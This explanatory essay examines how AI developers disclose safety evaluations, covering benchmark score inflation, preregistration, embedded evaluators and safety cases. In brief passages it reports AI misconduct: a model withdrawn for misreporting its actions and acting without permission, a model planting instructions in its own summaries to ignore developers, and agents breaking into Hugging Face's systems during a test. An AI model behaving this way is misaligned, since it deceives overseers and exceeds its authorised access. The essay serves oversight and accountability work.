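The denominators differ because different criteria apply to each test. Between them, the three reports partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, so each company could improve by copying the others. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing fully how testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

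Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently, though only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three authors then discussed the results and sent them to the companies for comment. The authors acknowledge that others could reasonably give different marks.

The virology results for o3 show how an omitted detail can mislead. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to find out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every right answer:

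| Version | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one right answer, as OpenAI reported | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the right answers, as SecureBio tested | 35% | 44% |

Readers of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this work than the earlier o1. Results on the harder version suggest that o3 was considerably better. The easier version may have become too easy to tell the two models apart. OpenAI couldn't have followed a recommendation that SecureBio hadn't yet published, and OpenAI's version also had slightly different questions. OpenAI said which format it had used but didn't explain how the format might affect the result, though in the same report it clearly explained the changes that made ProtocolQA harder.

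Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The results look much more serious beside the experts' scores than they do as a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favours the model.

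Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no sample questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a good score means the model can recall facts or plan the steps of an attack.

### Does fuller disclosure go with better research?

The Stanford index and STREAM can't measure whether the research is sound, because both score only what developers report. Researchers would have to score the same tests both for how completely the developer reported them and for how well it carried them out. The second score would have to come from people who had seen the unpublished records, because otherwise a careful but secretive developer would look the same as a careless one.

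Medicine already assesses how well a clinical trial is reported separately from how sound it is. The CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM, set out what researchers should report about a trial. To assess the trial's risk of bias, reviewers ask whether its design or conduct could have distorted the result. But they often have only the published report to work from, so they may not be able to tell whether a precaution was not taken or just not reported.

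For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is to compare the Stanford scores with the Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment. Among the eight companies with both, the rank correlation is about 0.73, so companies that disclosed more tended to get better grades. But some of that correlation could arise because the experts who gave the grades relied on public documents.

Individual cases don't settle the question either. OpenAI scored only 35 on the index, but had at least six engineers examine every problem in its coding audit. And a dishonest company can produce a complete report from a rigged test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A checklist for reporting emissions wouldn't have exposed that without independent tests of the cars.

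Disclosure makes it easier to find mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could show exactly why the coding tests were faulty because the problems and answers were public, and outsiders can check the examples. SecureBio could retest o3 and o1 because both models were available.

But publishing a test can also make it unreliable. Models could memorise answers to SWE-bench Verified because the problems and fixes were on the public web, where developers collect training data. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, but outsiders can't check those for faults in the same way. STREAM proposes a compromise in which the developer publishes one representative question, without any dangerous details, and describes how it built and graded the rest. That would give readers a much better idea of what Anthropic's 33 questions measure while keeping 32 of them out of the next model's training data.

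## Could disclosure be assessed before a model is released?

Disclosure can be assessed at least partly before a model is released, and outsiders began doing some of this in the autumn of 2026. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations examine its models and safety tests during training. But much of what these outsiders see will stay private. Nobody appears to have built an index that scores AI research for transparency before release, though researchers have proposed many of its components.

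### What disappears before release

The Stanford team scores what a company has published about a finished model. By then the company has made many decisions about its tests, and outsiders may never learn of them:

| Missing from the record | Example | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The company never wrote down which result would be too dangerous | Whether it moved the limit after seeing the score |
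| Discarded tests | It drops a benchmark on which the model did badly | Whether the published tests are typical |
| Failed runs | It repeats a test and keeps the best result | How much of the score is luck |
| Changed measures | It counts the best of five answers instead of the first | Whether the model improved |

A whole model can also go undisclosed if its developer cancels the release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said this was because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The public knows this because OpenAI chose to talk about it, and the company would have lost no points on the index by staying silent.

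### The best of 20 runs

If a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering each question on a 500-question test, its score will vary from run to run with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A single run will therefore usually give a score between 66% and 74%.

If the company runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best score, it can expect that score to be about 1.87 standard errors too high. That adds 3.8 points, although the model hasn't improved at all:

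| Independent runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 20 | 73.8% |
| 50 | 74.6% |

This calculation assumes that every question is equally uncertain. A real model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, so repeated runs on the same questions vary less. If only 100 of the 500 questions were uncertain, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly, the standard error would be 1 point and the best of 20 runs would add about 1.9 points.

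Publishing the code and prompts wouldn't reveal that a developer had reported only the best of 20 runs. An outsider who repeated the test would get 70% on average, 3.8 points below the reported score, but a gap of that size between two single runs is unremarkable because the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. Readers need to know how many runs there were. The average of all 20 would also be a much better estimate than any single run, with a standard error of less than half a point.

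### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a popular website, scores models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The paper identified 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten by Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

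Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a company allowed to choose would have published the 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

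Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing from more versions. They found that it raises the best score, but they report the size of the increase inconsistently. In one place, ten versions raise the score by about 100 points, and in another, 20 versions raise it by about 50.

The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed what Meta could have gained rather than what it did gain. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Choosing the best of several versions that really differ is also normal engineering, and users benefit if they get the version that won. But the winning score is still likely to be too high, because luck partly determines which version scores highest.

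Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. This would be a modest form of assessment before release. The site already tests the versions that companies discard, so it could count them without asking the companies for anything.

### Filing the plan first

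Preregistration would extend this idea to tests that a company runs on its own computers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how it works in natural language processing. Before starting, researchers file their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public website that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted questions for researchers to answer in such a plan.

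A developer's plan could state which version of the model it will test, which tests it will use, how many times it will run them and which result would stop the release. If the company in the example above had planned one run, the other 19 would visibly depart from the plan. If it had planned 20, it would have had to state whether it intended to report the average or the best result.

Researchers can file a plan without anyone reviewing it. In a registered report, however, a journal's reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments begin, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), this practice has helped psychologists publish more studies that found no effect. Researchers can also correct a bad design before they spend money on computing. *Reproducibility in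 Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that at least one computing journal, *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, allows preregistration.

Registered reports work because academics need journals to publish their papers. OpenAI can publish a system card whenever it likes, so a promise of publication gives it no reason to accept outside review. A regulator, a large customer or an index would have to provide one. The Stanford team could, for example, give a point for a dated test plan.

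The fullest proposal for openness before release comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The paper calls for researchers in this field to take these steps at the outset:

- preregister their protocols
- release their datasets
- release checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training
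- release the software they use for testing

Under one paper's proposal, alignment research material would go into repositories built for sharing and reuse, where other researchers could examine it continuously. The paper argues that alignment research matters to safety, and that engineers in other safety-critical fields must already provide evidence that others can fully review. Its precedents include clinical trial registries and the sharing of genetic data before publication.

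This would preserve nearly everything that disappears before release, but it depends on volunteers to do the auditing and suits universities better than large developers. According to the paper, the most worrying secrecy is at companies with the most capable systems. Those companies are unlikely to release checkpoints of an unfinished model, and they shouldn't release them if the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks.

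A transparency index could include yes-or-no questions about whether the developer filed a dated plan before the first test, reported the number of runs, listed every test it dropped, and explained every change in the metrics it used. An outsider would still need access to the company's records to check the answers.

### From data collection to internal use

Other proposals apply later in a project:

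| Stage | Who would assess | What they would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Company reviewers or an outside auditor | A log of sources, permissions and overlap with tests |
| Submitting a paper | The authors, then reviewers | Answers to a checklist |
| Posting a preprint (a paper that reviewers haven't yet approved) | Software, then a person | The manuscript |
| Using a model internally | Staff and embedded evaluators | Incidents, safeguards and changes to tests |

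A developer that records the source and terms of each dataset when it collects the data won't have to reconstruct them at release. It can also search the data for test questions before training, while it can still remove them. An auditor with access to these records could confirm that a public summary was complete without the developer having to publish them.

Some journals and conferences already use checklists to assess disclosure before publication. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* requires authors to assess their own work against a checklist before submitting it. The AI conference NeurIPS also has authors answer questions about their code, data and margins of error. Checklists take little effort and remind careful authors of things they forgot. But authors fill them in after finishing the experiments,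 when it is too late to write a plan for them. Developers can also avoid checklists entirely, because system cards don't go through a journal or conference.

Automated scoring of papers is at an early stage. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tests a program that gives manuscripts a first score, by comparing its scores with the results of peer review. Because the program's builders ran the study themselves, they preregistered their hypotheses, measures and exclusion rules to make it easier to check. They support using the score to decide which papers need human attention first, but not to reject any. The score doesn't measure transparency. A similar program could look for a missing plan or an unexplained change of measure, but it could search only the manuscript, and a well-written paper can omit 19 runs without any sign in the text that they are missing.

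Reports on internal use can reveal problems that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that some staff had used for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. The report let readers see that OpenAI had changed its tests and why.

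OpenAI now has a procedure for such disclosures. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, citing Axios, lists the first six. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions in 27 of its own summaries to ignore developers' messages. The procedure covers unreleased models, but OpenAI decides which incidents qualify and when the investigation is complete.

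### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators embedded in a company could check such decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

By then, an investigation at OpenAI had shown how much the terms of access matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the visit was planned for two days but took six, over three trips. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their choices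 in writing and redacting the report.

They also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the AI agents they used for analysis often left out key details or were wrong. Mother Jones isn't neutral about OpenAI, since its parent organisation has sued the company, but Greenblatt's remark is a useful warning for anyone assessing a whole research record.

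Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October, is the more open of the two companies' programmes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. OpenAI announced its agreements in November. The terms, as Clubic reports them for Anthropic and as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes or describes them for OpenAI, differ a lot:

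| Assessor | Subject | What the public should learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR's analyses, without a few kinds of information agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Findings within the agreed scope |
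| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. These rules are valuable because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

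Under a tighter restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

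The programme falls short of employee-like access. Transluce has six weeks, Apollo has four months, and METR's scope is narrower than it had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, Transluce will examine the tests, which readers of a system card can't do. OpenAI also intends to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

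The companies also choose their assessors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before, so those evaluators may not have METR's freedom to publish.

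### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI show what such an argument might contain:

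1. Training didn't reward the model for working against its developer.
2. Strong tests don't get it to do so.
3. It hasn't tried to do so during internal use.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, OpenAI would be able to tell.

Each claim needs evidence, and if the evidence is weak, a reader can see which claim fails. A system card may report the same tests without stating which conclusion depends on them.

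OpenAI's position on requiring safety cases has shifted. In September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A safety review could be much less demanding than a full safety case, so this isn't quite a rule that training must stop until a safety case has been made.

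Several of the September guidelines would preserve information that would otherwise be lost. OpenAI recommends setting thresholds that block a training run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, recording staff dissent and having senior leaders approve the run. A threshold set in advance serves much the same purpose as a preregistered plan, provided that someone outside the team knows what it was.

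The guidelines include public disclosure after incidents, but OpenAI can use a safety case to guide internal decisions without publishing it. For the safety case to count as disclosure, OpenAI would have to publish its claims, thresholds and any dissents, with dangerous details removed, or let an assessor publish a judgement of them.

Even a published safety case could be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are very informative about situations outside the test. If a safety case relies on such tests, describing them fully would let readers see this weakness but wouldn't fix it.

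### Would anyone follow the plan?

Medicine has the longest experience with preregistration. Registration creates a public record of trials that might otherwise go unnoticed. But researchers have repeatedly found trials whose results were published late or never, and trials whose published main outcome differed from the registered one.

Switching outcomes can turn a useless treatment into an apparent success. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. They can then present that outcome as the one they cared about. A registered plan exposes the switch only if a reader looks it up and compares it with the paper.

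AI developers could do the same with benchmarks. A company might register ten tests, run thirty and feature the three best in its announcement. An index that gave a point for filing a plan would reward this company as much as one that followed its plan. Scorers should therefore compare the plan with the system card before giving the point, which would take them more work.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that AI organizations will follow it. Chatbot Arena had a public policy for retiring models and officially listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 to users, without announcing it. Most of the largest developers ignored the EU's requirement to publish training summaries until they could be fined.

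Checklists are even easier to satisfy without changing anything, because authors fill them in themselves. A conference could check a random sample of papers against their code and publish the error rate. Authors would then have some reason to answer carefully, and readers would know how far to trust the answers.

Fear of embarrassment may also limit what people report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants blamed the lack of transparency in medical AI partly on a research culture that discourages open discussion of mistakes. They also suggested registries of approved AI tools as a source of evidence. Such registries are useful to hospitals, but they leave out tools that failed before approval.

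### Exploration, rivals and misuse

Researchers often object that they can't plan exploratory work. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) argues that copying preregistration directly from medicine is probably impractical because model development is inherently exploratory. It suggests other protections, such as regularly releasing new data or changing which data researchers use for training and testing.

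A company can preregister its final safety tests in detail, because by then it knows which model it wants to release and which dangers it is worried about. Preregistration makes less sense for earlier experiments, since engineers may try thousands of settings and a plan could be useless within months. The company can keep an automatic log of those instead. If it has a good reason to change the plan for its final tests, it can publish the reason with the result.

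Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and that the measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The fear is reasonable for secrets about architecture and training methods. Anthropic's agreement addresses it by withholding most architectural details and separating METR's embedded team from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

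A test plan reveals much less. Knowing that Google will run a coding benchmark five times wouldn't help OpenAI build a better model, though it might show that a release is near. Plans for tests on biological weapons or cyberattacks are more sensitive, because they may describe dangerous tasks. A government institute could hold those plans and later confirm whether the company followed them.

A developer could avoid most of the risk for ordinary plans by filing them sealed. It would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the plan that changes if anyone alters a word, and then release the plan with the model. Anyone could then check that the plan matched the fingerprint. A dishonest company could still seal 20 different plans and reveal the one that best fitted its results, so the registry would have to publish how many each company had filed.
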